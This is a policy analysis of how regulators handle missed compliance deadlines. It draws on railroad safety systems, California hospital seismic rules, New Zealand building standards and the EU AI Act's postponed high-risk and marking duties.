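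The proposal is not yet law. On 1 July 2026, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it published a draft report with more than 130 amendments, some simplifying the rules further and others restoring duties (Mondaq, *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*). The Parliament's health committee has since adopted a position that supports faster procedures but insists they must not lower patient safety standards (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*).

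### When the regulator is late

American agencies miss their own deadlines more often than they meet them, as the first section described. One count suggests that environmental rules have been particularly late. In 2013 William Yeatman looked at 200 rules the Environmental Protection Agency had issued since 1993 under three Clean Air Act programmes and found that 196 had missed their statutory deadlines, by an average of more than five and a half years.

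Yeatman worked for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against much federal regulation, and he used the figures to question the agency's competence. The dates are public, so anyone can check the count. But the three programmes he chose performed badly and may not represent the rest of the agency's work. The figures also don't show who was at fault, because an agency with staff for ten rules a year and deadlines for 20 will fall further behind every year, however competent it is.

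Such delays matter to firms that need the regulator's work before they can do their own. For example, the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties partly because technical standards were late. The railroads had to submit early documents describing the systems they meant to build, and approval took nearly 18 months, a fifth of the time between the law and the original deadline.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

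The number of late buildings is very weak evidence of why they are late. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 buildings to improve, the same contractors and the same five-year deadline, and each ends up with 400 late. In one, the ministry published the technical specification two years late, and owners ordered the work as soon as they could read it. In the other, the specification was ready on the first day, but owners ignored it for two years.

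The contractors' order books would show the difference. In the first country, orders arrive within weeks of the specification, while in the second, contractors have the instructions for two years but no work. The date of an order is therefore more informative than the fact that an owner has placed one, since an owner who orders in the month before the deadline may be acting only because she has started to worry about the fine. A non-refundable deposit is better evidence than a letter of intent.

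The railroads' spending on hardware similarly made their complaints about software more believable, because a company that had bought and installed equipment for thousands of locomotives could not easily recover the money.

Plans are weaker evidence, because writing one takes little effort. Every railroad that had to file an implementation plan had done so by 2010. By 2015 most expected to be late, and none had updated its plan to show this, although the rules required it. The auditors found that the regulator often lacked realistic timetables for checking progress.

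But the railroads had little reason to be honest. The regulator could not give full approval to a plan that missed the legal date, and one commuter railroad that filed such a plan found it in a "suspended state". Similarly, when California admitted that some of its cities would miss the 1987 air-quality deadline, it got closer scrutiny than states that promised to meet it. A regulator that wants accurate plans has to make it safe to file a plan that shows a late date.

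Comparing similar firms is often more useful. The four largest freight railroads were jointly developing the standards for the same system, and they gave the auditors these estimates in 2015:

| Railroad | Route miles to equip | Locomotives to equip | Tenants | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 11,350 | 6,000 | 260 | December 2017 |
| Union Pacific | 21,009 | 6,532 | 204 | December 2018 |
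| CSX | 11,067 | 3,900 | 79 | December 2020 |
| Norfolk Southern | 9,560 | 3,400 | 56 | December 2020 |

All four railroads expected to miss the 2015 deadline, which suggests a shared obstacle such as the unfinished server. But that obstacle can't explain why CSX expected to need three years more than BNSF, when CSX had a similar length of track and fewer locomotives and tenants. CSX may have been delaying unnecessarily, but it was also installing a second system on part of its network, and its estimate may simply have been more cautious. The difference still gives the regulator a reason to question CSX first.

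This test has two weaknesses. Firms that finish early may have used up the scarce suppliers, so their success doesn't prove that the rest could have done the same. If every firm is late, they may all face the same obstacle, or they may have agreed to wait, as the US government alleged of the carmakers in the 1960s. Orders and spending help distinguish these two cases, because firms that have agreed to wait have no reason to buy equipment early.

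A regulator can use any of these tests only if it collects the information in time. The railroads' annual reports often left out the problems the companies were having, and officials admitted that they could not use the reports to track individual companies. Responses to the Federal Railroad Administration's first detailed survey of each railroad's progress were due on 15 September 2015, almost seven years after the law was passed and three and a half months before the deadline.

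## What extensions do

Once a regulator knows why firms are late, it has to decide how to respond. It can give every firm a later date, give more time only to firms that meet conditions, exempt some firms, or keep the date and not enforce it. It can also relax the standard so that some late buildings comply without any work.

| Form of relief | Who gets it | What they give in return | What others may conclude |
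|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket extension | Everyone covered | Nothing | Waiting was safe and may be safe again |
| Conditional extension | Applicants who meet the conditions | A plan with milestones, often proof of need | Early work may earn more time |
| Exemption | Cases with a stated reason | Evidence of the reason | It is worth looking for a reason |
| Non-enforcement | Anyone the regulator leaves alone | Nothing | The regulator may not act next time either |
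| Relaxed standard | Cases that pass the new test | Sometimes a fresh assessment | Work done now may prove unnecessary |

A regulator needs no new law to leave a deadline unenforced, but this protects firms less than an extension does. The American railroads faced modest fines in 2015 and still wanted Congress to extend the deadline, because a regulator's decision not to fine them would not have bound their insurers or the courts.

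The public may not notice when a rule is not enforced. California requires hospitals to tell the state when their plans for earthquake work change. *Seismic Compliance Plan and Delays Beyond the 2030 Deadline* (Sumer, 2025), a presentation by the official who supervises compliance, reports that many hospitals had sent no updates in 24 years. The state had moved their deadline several times in that period, so many of the plans must have changed.

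A blanket extension works best when everyone has the same problem and a little time will solve it. California postponed new minimum staffing levels for psychiatric hospitals from 31 January to 1 June 2026, after hospitals warned that more than 800 beds would close immediately, according to Holland & Knight's *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios For Acute Psychiatric Hospitals*. *San Diego psychiatric hospitals have more time to meet new state* (de Marco, 2026) reports that one San Diego hospital had told the state it took 67 days on average to hire a nurse. The four-month delay was therefore long enough to fill an ordinary vacancy, but not to train more nurses. Beds closed in at least four counties in the first week of the new rules.

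### California's two hospital standards

California's hospitals have had almost every kind of relief. In 1971 an earthquake at Sylmar, near Los Angeles, killed 64 people and brought down several hospital buildings. The state then required new hospitals to withstand earthquakes and keep working afterwards. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake damaged 11 hospitals, and eight in Los Angeles County had to evacuate some or all of their patients. The newer hospitals generally stood up well, although some had nonstructural damage, such as to pipes and equipment.

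Later that year the state passed a law setting two standards for existing hospitals. By 1 January 2008, buildings used for acute care (round-the-clock inpatient treatment) had to be unlikely to collapse in an earthquake. By 1 January 2030, they must also be able to keep working after one, which requires measures such as bracing equipment and storing enough water for 72 hours. Many of the older buildings would be at least 50 years old by 2030, and their owners would probably want to replace them anyway.

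The state set these dates with little idea of the cost. *Updating the Costs of Compliance for California's Hospital Seismic Safety Standards* (Preston, LaTourrette and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organisation RAND, found that nobody had formally compared costs and benefits before the law took effect. The state also provided no money for the work. When hospitals finished assessing their buildings in January 2001, they had seven years left to deal with the 1,027 buildings, about 40% of the total, that were at significant risk of collapse.

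### Five rounds of relief for the first standard

The state had already begun to grant more time.

| Law | New date | Who could get it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | January 2013 | Hospitals with a collapse-risk building from before 1973 | Move basic services by 2013 into buildings close to the 2030 standard, or upgrade the old building |
| 2006 and later changes | Up to two years more, and September 2015 in a few places | Mostly buildings already under construction | Plans and permits by set dates, and reasonable progress |
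| 2007 | January 2020 | City and county hospitals, and others in severe financial hardship | Replace the buildings by 2020 |
| 2011 | Up to January 2020 | Hospitals that already had an extension | A schedule by September 2012, building plans and proof of funds by January 2015, a permit by July 2018 |
| 2018 | July 2022, or January 2025 for a rebuild | Hospitals that would miss the 2020 date | An application by April 2019 and a compliance plan |

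These conditions come from *Changes to Seismic Safety Law* by HCAI, the state department that regulates hospital buildings, and from California's *Senate Bill No. 1432* (2024), which reprints the older provisions.

None of these was a blanket extension. The first was a good trade in principle, because a hospital got five more years to meet the collapse standard if it came close to the 2030 standard 17 years early. But in 2011, a hospital that had accepted these terms but was not going to meet them could apply for up to seven more years. A condition does little if a hospital that fails to meet it can get another extension.

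The 2011 law had better conditions because it required a series of steps that officials could check years before the final date. A hospital with no building plans in January 2015 was clearly at risk of missing that date, and the state still had five years to act. One of the earlier provisions also let the state withdraw an extension if construction stopped for a year without good cause.

Relaxing the standard did more than any of the extension laws to reduce the number of hospital buildings that needed work by the deadline. In 2009, a year after the original deadline, California still had 825 buildings at risk of collapse, only about 200 fewer than in 2001. By 2010, just 145 needed work before the 2013 deadline. Many buildings had passed without repairs, because the state let owners reassess them with a computer model called Hazus and in 2010 raised the level of risk at which a building failed.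 Extensions accounted for some of the rest of the drop.

The original ratings were cruder, so the reassessment may well have been right, and rebuilding a hospital because of an inaccurate rating would have been wasteful. Raising the threshold is harder to defend on those grounds, because it changed how much risk the state would accept. Under either change, owners of a reclassified building no longer had to strengthen it by 2013, but they still had to meet the 2030 standard. Preston and colleagues concluded that this moved most of the work to the later deadline.

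By late 2024, about 20 facilities still had at least one building that fell short of the first standard, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. The California Hospital Association, the industry's trade association, reported in *California's Hospital Seismic Standards* (2025) that all but "a small handful" of hospitals had met it, and predicted in *2030 Seismic Requirements* that every hospital would do so by mid-2026. Compliance was therefore nearly complete by 2025, 17 years late and after the state had made the test easier to pass.

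In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have given more time to four of the last few hospitals with collapse-risk buildings, which had ten such buildings between them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In *SB 1119 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) acknowledged that the hospitals could face fines or lose their licences, but said he could not in good faith leave patients in buildings that might collapse. The Bond Buyer reported that supporters of the bill blamed the delay mainly on the pandemic.

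### The 2030 standard and the vetoed extension

Far more hospitals fall short of the second standard than were left with collapse-risk buildings, even by the lowest estimate. KFF Health News counted 674 non-compliant buildings at 251 of the state's 410 hospitals. The hospital association's figure is similar, with 62% of hospitals non-compliant in 2025. World Journal's *灣區醫院重建 接軌抗震新標準*, a Chinese-language report from June 2026, puts the 2025 share at 45%, citing a trade publication's analysis of state data.

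RAND estimated that meeting the 2030 standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion, depending on whether hospitals strengthen old buildings or replace them, and on how fast construction prices rise. The hospital association, which paid for the study, has since said that hospitals have spent $60 billion on earthquake work and need another $75 billion.

These totals include much more than earthquake protection, because a hospital that replaces a ward from 1960 also gets a modern one. In 2002, RAND put the cost of meeting the law at $41.7 billion, of which only $3 billion was strictly for earthquake safety. RAND dropped the distinction in 2007 because hospitals had no practical way to do the earthquake work alone. The larger number is the right one for judging whether a hospital can afford to comply, since the hospital has to pay the whole sum, but it overstates what the safety rule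 costs society.

The California Hospital Association's bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have let any hospital apply for an extension of up to five years, to January 2035. Applicants would have had to file a compliance plan and a financial plan and agree on milestones with the state, but they would not have had to show financial need or past efforts to comply. The governor's officials had proposed limiting the extension to three years and to hospitals in need. The association opposed these limits in its *CEO Message*, saying they would remove the immediate relief its members wanted.

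Newsom vetoed this bill too. His *SB 1432 Veto Message* (2024) pointed out that hospitals had known about the 2030 date for 30 years. He said that any extension should be granted case by case to hospitals with "demonstrated need and a clear path to compliance", with strong enforcement.

He instead signed a narrower law that let small, rural and district hospitals, and those with a state loan for distressed hospitals, apply for up to three more years, to January 2033. (A district hospital belongs to a local public body with its own taxes.) The state wrote to about 130 facilities that might qualify. Hospitals in larger groups generally had to meet a further test, such as showing that the whole group was in financial distress. If the group's finances recover, the hospital has to finish sooner.

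Applicants had to file a plan by 1 January 2026 with a method, dates and milestones for every building. A hospital that misses a milestone can face a fine, and the state can hold up permits for its other construction. The state may also grant two more years, to 2035, for continued financial distress or for causes beyond a hospital's control, such as a shortage of builders. It will not consider these requests before January 2030, so hospitals cannot secure the extra time early, but they already know they can ask for it. The bill that Newsom vetoed also had a final date of 2035.

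The 2030 date still stood for everyone else in August 2026, when HCAI published its latest timeline. Hospitals must have permits by March 2028 for work on equipment and utilities, and those that are not ready must update their plans every year. Many are building. Kaiser Permanente, a large health group, expects to open a replacement hospital in San Jose in 2029, and Sutter Health has proposed a $1 billion tower in Emeryville to replace its medical centre in Berkeley. In *Suffolk sees hospital construction crunch ahead of California's earthquake rule* (Obando, 2026), two construction executives warned that the deadline was putting pressure on equipment deliveries and prices. This is the queue described in the previous section, and it had formed more than three years before the deadline.

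### New Zealand's earthquake-prone buildings

New Zealand extended its deadlines before deciding what the standard should be. In February 2011 an earthquake in Christchurch killed 185 people, including 115 in a single concrete office building and others hit by falling brickwork in the street. A law in force from July 2017 required councils to identify "earthquake-prone" buildings, broadly those that met less than 34% of the standard for a new building.

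The owner then had to strengthen or demolish the building within 15 years in areas of high earthquake risk, 25 in areas of medium risk and 35 in areas of low risk. In high- and medium-risk areas, owners of priority buildings, including schools, emergency hospitals and masonry that could fall onto a busy street, had half as long. Owners of the most important heritage buildings could apply for up to ten more years, and councils could exempt buildings whose collapse would do little harm, such as rarely used halls.

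In April 2024 the government announced a review of the system and a four-year extension, which became law that November. The extension applied to every earthquake-prone building whose deadline had not already passed, and ministers could add up to two more years. Owners did not have to show that they had done anything to get it. Without the extension, the seven-and-a-half-year deadline for a priority building identified in July 2017 would have passed in January 2025.

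There was a good reason for the extension: without it, many owners might have paid for work that the review was about to make unnecessary. In September 2025 the building minister, Chris Penk, announced that the government would abandon the percentage rating. The new rules would focus on unreinforced masonry and on concrete buildings of three or more storeys, and would not apply in Auckland, where earthquakes are less likely. About 2,900 buildings would no longer need strengthening. The government estimated that owners would save more than NZ$8.2 billion, and argued that the old rules had cost them far too much for the safety gained.

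The extension was less sensible for the other buildings. A brick façade above a busy Wellington pavement counted as dangerous under the old rules and would under the new ones, but its owner got the same four years as the owner of a low building in Auckland. Ministers probably could not have predicted every detail of the new system in April 2024, but unreinforced masonry was always likely to stay in it, so they could have kept the deadlines for these buildings and postponed the rest.

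The review took 17 months, while the extension lasted 48. Some of the difference was reasonable, because owners also needed time to plan for the new rules. A shorter extension would have given less time to owners whose duties were not going to change.

### Whether extensions breed delay

Opponents of extensions often argue that each one causes the next, because firms that have seen a deadline move expect it to move again, so they invest less in complying and more of them miss the new date. This is possible under the incentive model in an earlier section, but whether it happened in California and New Zealand depends on whether each of these steps occurred there.

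Many Californian hospitals seem to have expected more time. Los Angeles Business Journal's *State's Seismic Safety Mandates Are Costly*, an opinion piece, says that many in the industry thought the 2024 extension bill would become law, and that after the veto their facilities were "now scrambling" to comply or convert their buildings. This is one writer's account, but the expectation was reasonable, because the bill had passed its Assembly health committee 14 to 0.

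It is less clear that past extensions caused hospitals to expect leniency. The state had repeatedly moved the first deadline, but the 2030 date had not changed in 30 years. Hospitals would also have had a simpler reason to expect leniency even if the state had kept every earlier deadline, because it could hardly stop inpatient care in buildings at 251 hospitals.

The evidence that hospitals then invested less is mixed. RAND found little change in the number of non-compliant buildings between its 2002 and 2007 studies, soon after the first extension. That is consistent with lower investment, but also with the hospital association's claim that a construction project can take more than ten years. On that timescale, the original deadline was too early for rebuilding, whatever owners believed about extensions. A hospital that began designing a replacement in January 2001, as soon as it had assessed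 its buildings, might have worked without delay and still not finished until 2011, after the deadline.

This explanation doesn't work for the 2030 standard. Hospitals had 36 years to meet it, enough for three ten-year projects. The association says the pandemic set some back by at least three years, but that wouldn't explain a hospital's failure to start in the 26 years before 2020.

Lack of money could explain the missed deadlines. American Hospital Association (2019) summarised RAND's finding that one in three Californian hospitals was in financial distress, and that the share could exceed half as hospitals complied with the standards. San Fernando Valley Business Journal found that 47 of the 75 largest hospitals in Los Angeles County were losing money on their operations at the end of 2022. A hospital in that position may be unable to borrow, and a more certain deadline would not change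 that.

But hospitals' finances vary widely. KFF Health News cites early 2024 margins of 13% for the most profitable quarter of hospitals and minus 5% for the least profitable quarter. Poverty also can't explain unfinished earthquake work at a hospital that has money and spends it on something else. Community Regional Medical Center in Fresno needs about $2 billion of earthquake work. According to Fresnoland, it has faced criticism and a lawsuit for funding a $1 billion expansion of another campus. Its managers chose to do the expansion first, though they may have had good medical reasons.

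Alameda Hospital is the best single case for the argument that extensions delay work. In 2022 its supporters got a bill through the California legislature to give it more time, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The hospital and its district then used money from a local property tax to help back a loan for the $25 million retrofit, which they expect to finish in 2027. If Newsom had signed the bill, they would probably have started later. However, RAND put the average cost of a retrofit at more than $92 million per building, and a hospital facing a cost that high might have closed if it had been refused more time.

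Mendocino's coastal hospital district is harder to classify. *Mendocino Coast hospital board to vote Thursday on borrowing* (Coryell, 2026) reported that the district's board was due to vote in October 2026 on borrowing up to $20 million for earthquake work, though it had $18.7 million in the bank. A tax that helps pay the district's bills ends in 2030. It would be unfair to call the district unwilling, because funding most of the work today would use up savings that it may need soon afterwards.

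Even without extensions, owners had a reason to wait, because the state might later require less of them. The original law required buildings that were merely unlikely to collapse to reach the highest structural rating by 2030, although some newer hospitals could stay in use with a lower rating. The state recognised this inconsistency and offered a less demanding upgrade from 2017. A hospital that had paid for the full upgrade in 2012 had therefore done more than it needed to. So had an owner who, in 2006, replaced a collapse-risk building that the state's computer model would have reclassified a few years later.

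Owners benefited from waiting even more clearly under New Zealand's overhaul, because some who had done nothing would no longer have to do anything. The badly chosen standard explains this at least as well as the extension does. If the government had kept every deadline and still changed the standard in 2025, most Auckland owners would have gained by waiting, because their deadlines were decades away.

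The last step, that more firms miss each later date, has the least support. The number of hospitals that did not meet California's first standard fell over successive extensions until only a few remained. American railroads used a conditional two-year extension and finished within it. Neither case shows that extensions are harmless, because both groups might have finished sooner without them, but in both cases the number of misses did not grow with each new date.

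The three-year relief for small hospitals might provide a better test. A hospital with 50 beds can apply, but one with 51 must qualify on other grounds. If the slightly larger hospitals are much further ahead in 2030, and both groups started with similar buildings and finances, the prospect of more time is a likely cause of the gap. Small hospitals can also get state grants, which could complicate the comparison.

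Until someone makes a comparison like this, the effect of an extension is difficult to separate from the reasons for granting it. A hospital that gets more time because it is poor may miss the next deadline for the same reason. A simple count would show that hospitals with extensions are often late again, even if the extensions had no effect.

### The cost to those who complied

Suppose two hospitals each need a $92 million retrofit, and one finishes on time while the other gets a five-year extension. If both pay 5% interest, the late hospital saves about $4.6 million a year in interest, or $23 million over the five years. The other hospital gets nothing for complying, and may have paid for the work by putting off buying scanners.

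This comparison leaves out construction prices. If they also rise by 5% a year, the late hospital's retrofit will cost about $117 million, and the delay will have saved it nothing. The hospital will probably also have to compete for builders, because many others will be trying to finish at the same time. An extension alone may be worth less to a late hospital than it first appears. A late hospital gains much more if the state relaxes the standard during the extra time, because the hospital then avoids some of the work altogether.

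People who complied early may accept a change in the rules if it is justified. An owner in Auckland who strengthened a low-risk building in 2022 has a fair complaint, but making her neighbours waste their money too would not help her. It would be fairer to compensate her, or at least give her some credit under the new rules. Similarly, the UK's energy standard for rented homes counts money that landlords spend before the regulations exist.

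Alameda's residents are better off, even if the state later excuses other hospitals. They have paid for work that some places may avoid, but their hospital will be more likely to function when the bridges and tunnels to the mainland are shut.

### The cost of closing a hospital

Refusing an extension can also lead to deaths. Providence Mission Hospital in Laguna Beach, south of Los Angeles, would need about $300 million of earthquake work and another $50 million of electrical and plumbing work. Its chief executive told the city council in January 2026 that the hospital planned to stop providing inpatient and emergency care (*Laguna Beach to launch effort to keep local emergency room*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). California doesn't allow an emergency department to operate without a full hospital around it, so the city may lose its only emergency department. RAND warned in 2019 that decisions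 like this could reduce the state's hospital capacity by 2030 (The Tribune, 2019).

The law stops acute care in buildings that miss the deadline, but an owner can move patients to a compliant building or use the old one for something else. The hospital association therefore overstates the effect when it says that any hospital that misses the deadline will have to close. A hospital with only one suitable building, however, may in effect have to.

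Waiting also carries risk. Newsom cited a federal forecast of a 72% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike northern California by 2043. The forecast covers 30 years, so if the risk is the same every year, it is about 4% a year, or 19% over a five-year extension. The risk to any particular hospital is much lower, because one earthquake would seriously damage hospitals in only part of the region. Losing an emergency department, by contrast, affects patients from the first day.

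The case for refusing more time is strong for a building that might collapse, because patients and staff inside could die, and weaker for one that will probably stand but might not be usable. Closing the second kind of hospital is meant to ensure that the town has care after an earthquake, but the town will then certainly have no hospital when the earthquake comes. Newsom's answer was that a hospital that stops working is worse than no hospital, because rescuers have to evacuate its patients when other people need help. That is a good reason to move the most fragile patients elsewhere, but a less convincing reason to close the emergency department.

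The state could reduce this conflict without giving anyone more time by allowing standalone emergency departments in places like Laguna Beach, or by paying for more of the work. Its grants for small and rural hospitals come to only $2–3 million a year, plus a one-time payment of $50 million, which would not cover one average building.

The state could also use penalties that do not take beds away from patients, such as holding up permits for other construction. A hospital that wants a new outpatient wing would have a reason to meet its milestones, and the state could impose the penalty without causing an emergency. If the rule had applied in Fresno, it might have stopped the hospital from putting the expansion first. But the state created this penalty for hospitals that get the three-year relief, and roughly half of the 251 hospitals that fall short can't qualify for that relief. For those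 hospitals, which include most of the largest, the main sanction in January 2030 will be to stop inpatient care in the buildings that fail.

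## Postponed deadlines for high-risk AI in the European Union and Colorado

An EU law postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Colorado had replaced its own AI law in May, less than seven weeks before firms were due to comply. Both governments gave all the firms covered more time.

| Duty in the AI Act | Original compliance date | Compliance date since July 2026 |
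|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI output, systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI output, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

### What a provider has to do

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has one of the listed uses or is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which began the postponement, names the main requirements as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is a listed use, would have to check its data for bias, write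 technical documentation, make sure a recruiter can oversee the software, protect it from attack, and keep monitoring it after the sale.

These requirements leave engineers a lot to decide. For example, they don't specify whether a firm has done enough about bias if the software shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 27% of equally qualified women. A harmonised standard should specify which tests to run and what to record. Following a standard is voluntary, but a firm that follows one published in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A firm that invents its own tests has to persuade the authority that they are good enough.

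The firm could therefore have tested its software in 2026 without any standard. An AI provider mostly lacked assurance that a regulator would accept what it had done. That is a lesser obstacle than the American railroads faced, since they could not use a server that did not work yet, but guessing wrong can still be expensive for the firm.

### How the standards slipped

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the dates that followed. The standards were due in April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025, two years into the work, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and the bodies missed that one too.

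The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, 18 months after the original due date. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others, including any that would help the recruitment firm with its bias tests, were still in development.

The original timetable gave firms about 15 months with the standards before the compliance date for listed uses. To get the same 15 months before the new date of December 2027, firms would have needed every standard by early September 2026, so the new timetable was already behind when the first standard appeared.

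The Commission's guidance was late as well. In November 2025, less than nine months before the old deadline, it was still preparing a dozen sets of guidelines, including one on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. The amending law gives the Commission new deadlines, but some are tight. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of listed systems must comply. If the Commission misses that date by as much as American agencies usually miss theirs, providers will get the guidance after their own deadline.

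Some national authorities were not ready either. According to *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026), a Polish news article, Poland's AI supervisor could not inspect or fine firms until 28 October 2026, nearly three months after the act's general compliance date. The Commission also reported delays in approving the independent bodies that assess some systems. These delays are a good reason to postpone the duties for regulated products, but not for most listed uses. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's amending law, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed uses that can currently need an outside assessor.

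### A trigger with a backstop, or a fixed date

The Commission wanted the duties to start once the tools for compliance were ready. It would issue a decision confirming that enough of them existed. Listed uses would have to comply six months after the decision, and regulated products 12 months after it. If the decision never came, the duties would start on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

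| Date of the Commission's decision | Listed uses comply from | Regulated products comply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), removed the trigger and kept the two backstops as fixed dates. Parliament also said the Commission should have its supporting measures in place in time, "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to the fixed dates, and the final law repeats Parliament's reasoning.

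Parliament's version could never start the duties earlier than the Commission's plan and might start them several months later, even though it sounds stricter. In return, it gives providers a fixed date to budget for. Under the Commission's plan, the recruitment firm might have learned in January 2027 that it had until July, which is a short time if it has to retrain a model and rewrite its documentation.

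The trigger was also weak because the tools could include the Commission's own guidelines as well as harmonised standards, so the Commission would have been judging whether its own work was good enough to start the countdown to the deadline. Firms that wanted more time would have had a reason to lobby against every draft, because each month without a decision would have delayed their duties by a month.

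If the standards arrive in November 2027, both versions would still require firms to comply that December. Lawmakers would have to either enforce duties that firms still found unclear or postpone them again. The last postponement took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would need to propose another by early April 2027.

A deadline can be more believable when the procedure for changing it is slow, as it was for the shipping sulphur limit. This effect is weaker for the AI Act, because lawmakers have already changed its deadline six days before it was due.

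### What the late change did to firms

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council's copy of the law, records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later because lawmakers wanted it in force before 2 August.

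Providers had known since November 2025 that the Commission wanted a delay, and since March 2026 that Parliament did too. In terms of the earlier incentive model, the probability of an extension rose sharply while the original deadline was still law. A cautious provider had to keep spending money to meet a deadline that it could see was likely to move.

Suppose the recruitment firm needed €1 million of work. At 8% interest, delaying it for 16 months would save about €107,000. If the firm did the work on time and later had to redo a fifth of it to match the new standards, that would cost another €200,000. So the missing standards were a stronger reason to wait than the interest, and would have been even if nobody had expected an extension.

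The amending law also reduced some duties. Under the original act, only the very smallest firms could use a simplified quality management system, but now all small and medium-sized firms can. A company with 100 staff that built the full system for August 2026 did more than the law now requires. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component too, so it no longer covers a feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless the feature's failure would endanger someone.

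Firms that prepared early still benefit, because they can show customers their tests now and are less likely to be looking for scarce specialists in the autumn of 2027. The amending law also helps them by letting providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards to look for bias before the duties apply.

It is unclear how many firms would have been ready on 2 August 2026. The Commission received 718 responses to its first round of consultations on simplifying digital rules and 513 to a later one, and 106 small and medium-sized firms responded to a separate panel. It reported broad support for simpler rules, but its summary gives no figure for readiness. Any such figure would have needed careful interpretation, since a firm that hopes for a delay has a reason to say it isn't ready. The case for delay therefore rests on the missing standards and authorities,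 which anyone can check.

### Launching before the date

The AI Act's legacy provision, described in the first section, exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the compliance date until their design changes significantly. When lawmakers postponed that date, they extended the exemption to systems released in the meantime, so the delay will last much longer than 16 months for some systems.

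Suppose providers launch ten new systems with listed uses every month. The 16-month delay then lets another 160 onto the market before the cut-off, and these stay exempt until providers significantly redesign them. If providers redesign a quarter of the remaining exempt systems each year, 90 will still be exempt after two years. Under the original timetable, all 160 would have had to comply from the day they went on sale.

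A provider that plans to launch in early 2028 now has a reason to launch sooner, because one lawful sale by 1 December 2027 is enough to secure the exemption. A rival that starts selling on 3 December has to meet all the requirements first, even if its customers and risks are identical.

The exemption is less attractive for an unfinished product, because a thorough redesign would bring in the full set of duties. More seriously, a provider that finds bias in an exempt system may prefer a small correction to a redesign, to avoid those duties. For systems intended for public authorities, the August 2030 deadline limits how long this can last, but a private employer could go on using an exempt system indefinitely.

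### The marking duty of 2 December 2026

Lawmakers treated older systems differently when they postponed the duty to mark AI output. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed six more months for systems already on sale, Parliament proposed three, and they settled on four. The extra time ended on 2 December 2026 for all of these older systems, whether or not their design had changed.

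Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report from the following day, describes three methods:

- A provider can attach signed information about a file's origin to the file.
- It can hide a pattern in the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a recording, which can survive cropping and compression.
- For text, it can nudge the model towards certain words, so that a detector with the right key can spot the pattern.

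The pattern in text is the easiest to lose. Infostart notes that it can vanish if someone rewrites the sentences a little or translates them into English and back. So even if a provider marks every answer its chatbot gives, a teacher may be unable to detect that an essay came from the chatbot.

The Commission released its guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began, and did not publish them in the Official Journal until 12 November. It had also approved a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to use at least two marking techniques together. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) that signatories can rely on the code's measures to show compliance, while other firms have to demonstrate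 that their own methods meet the act's requirements.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to compliance, because firms can sign before their tools work or comply without signing. It is too early to say how many older systems were marking their output on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Two bans began on the same day, covering AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The law firm William Fry, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), points out that a provider can break them without intending such use, if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers created these bans in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties, and gave firms about four months to comply. Because lawmakers did not wait for a harmonised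 standard, providers have to judge for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate. Much the same uncertainty justified the delay for high-risk systems.

### Whether the delay was justified

The Commission argued that delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up authorities "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs for businesses and public authorities". It estimated that its whole package of changes, which included postponing the deadlines, would save between €297 million and €433 million. The argument about compliance costs is strongest for technical requirements such as robustness, where a firm might pay for a year of testing and then learn that the standard requires different tests.

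Opponents of delay can point to the risks that the duties address. The amending law itself lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. If biased software rejects a woman for a job in early 2027, she will not have the protection that the original act promised. She can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but she may have no way of knowing that the software was at fault.

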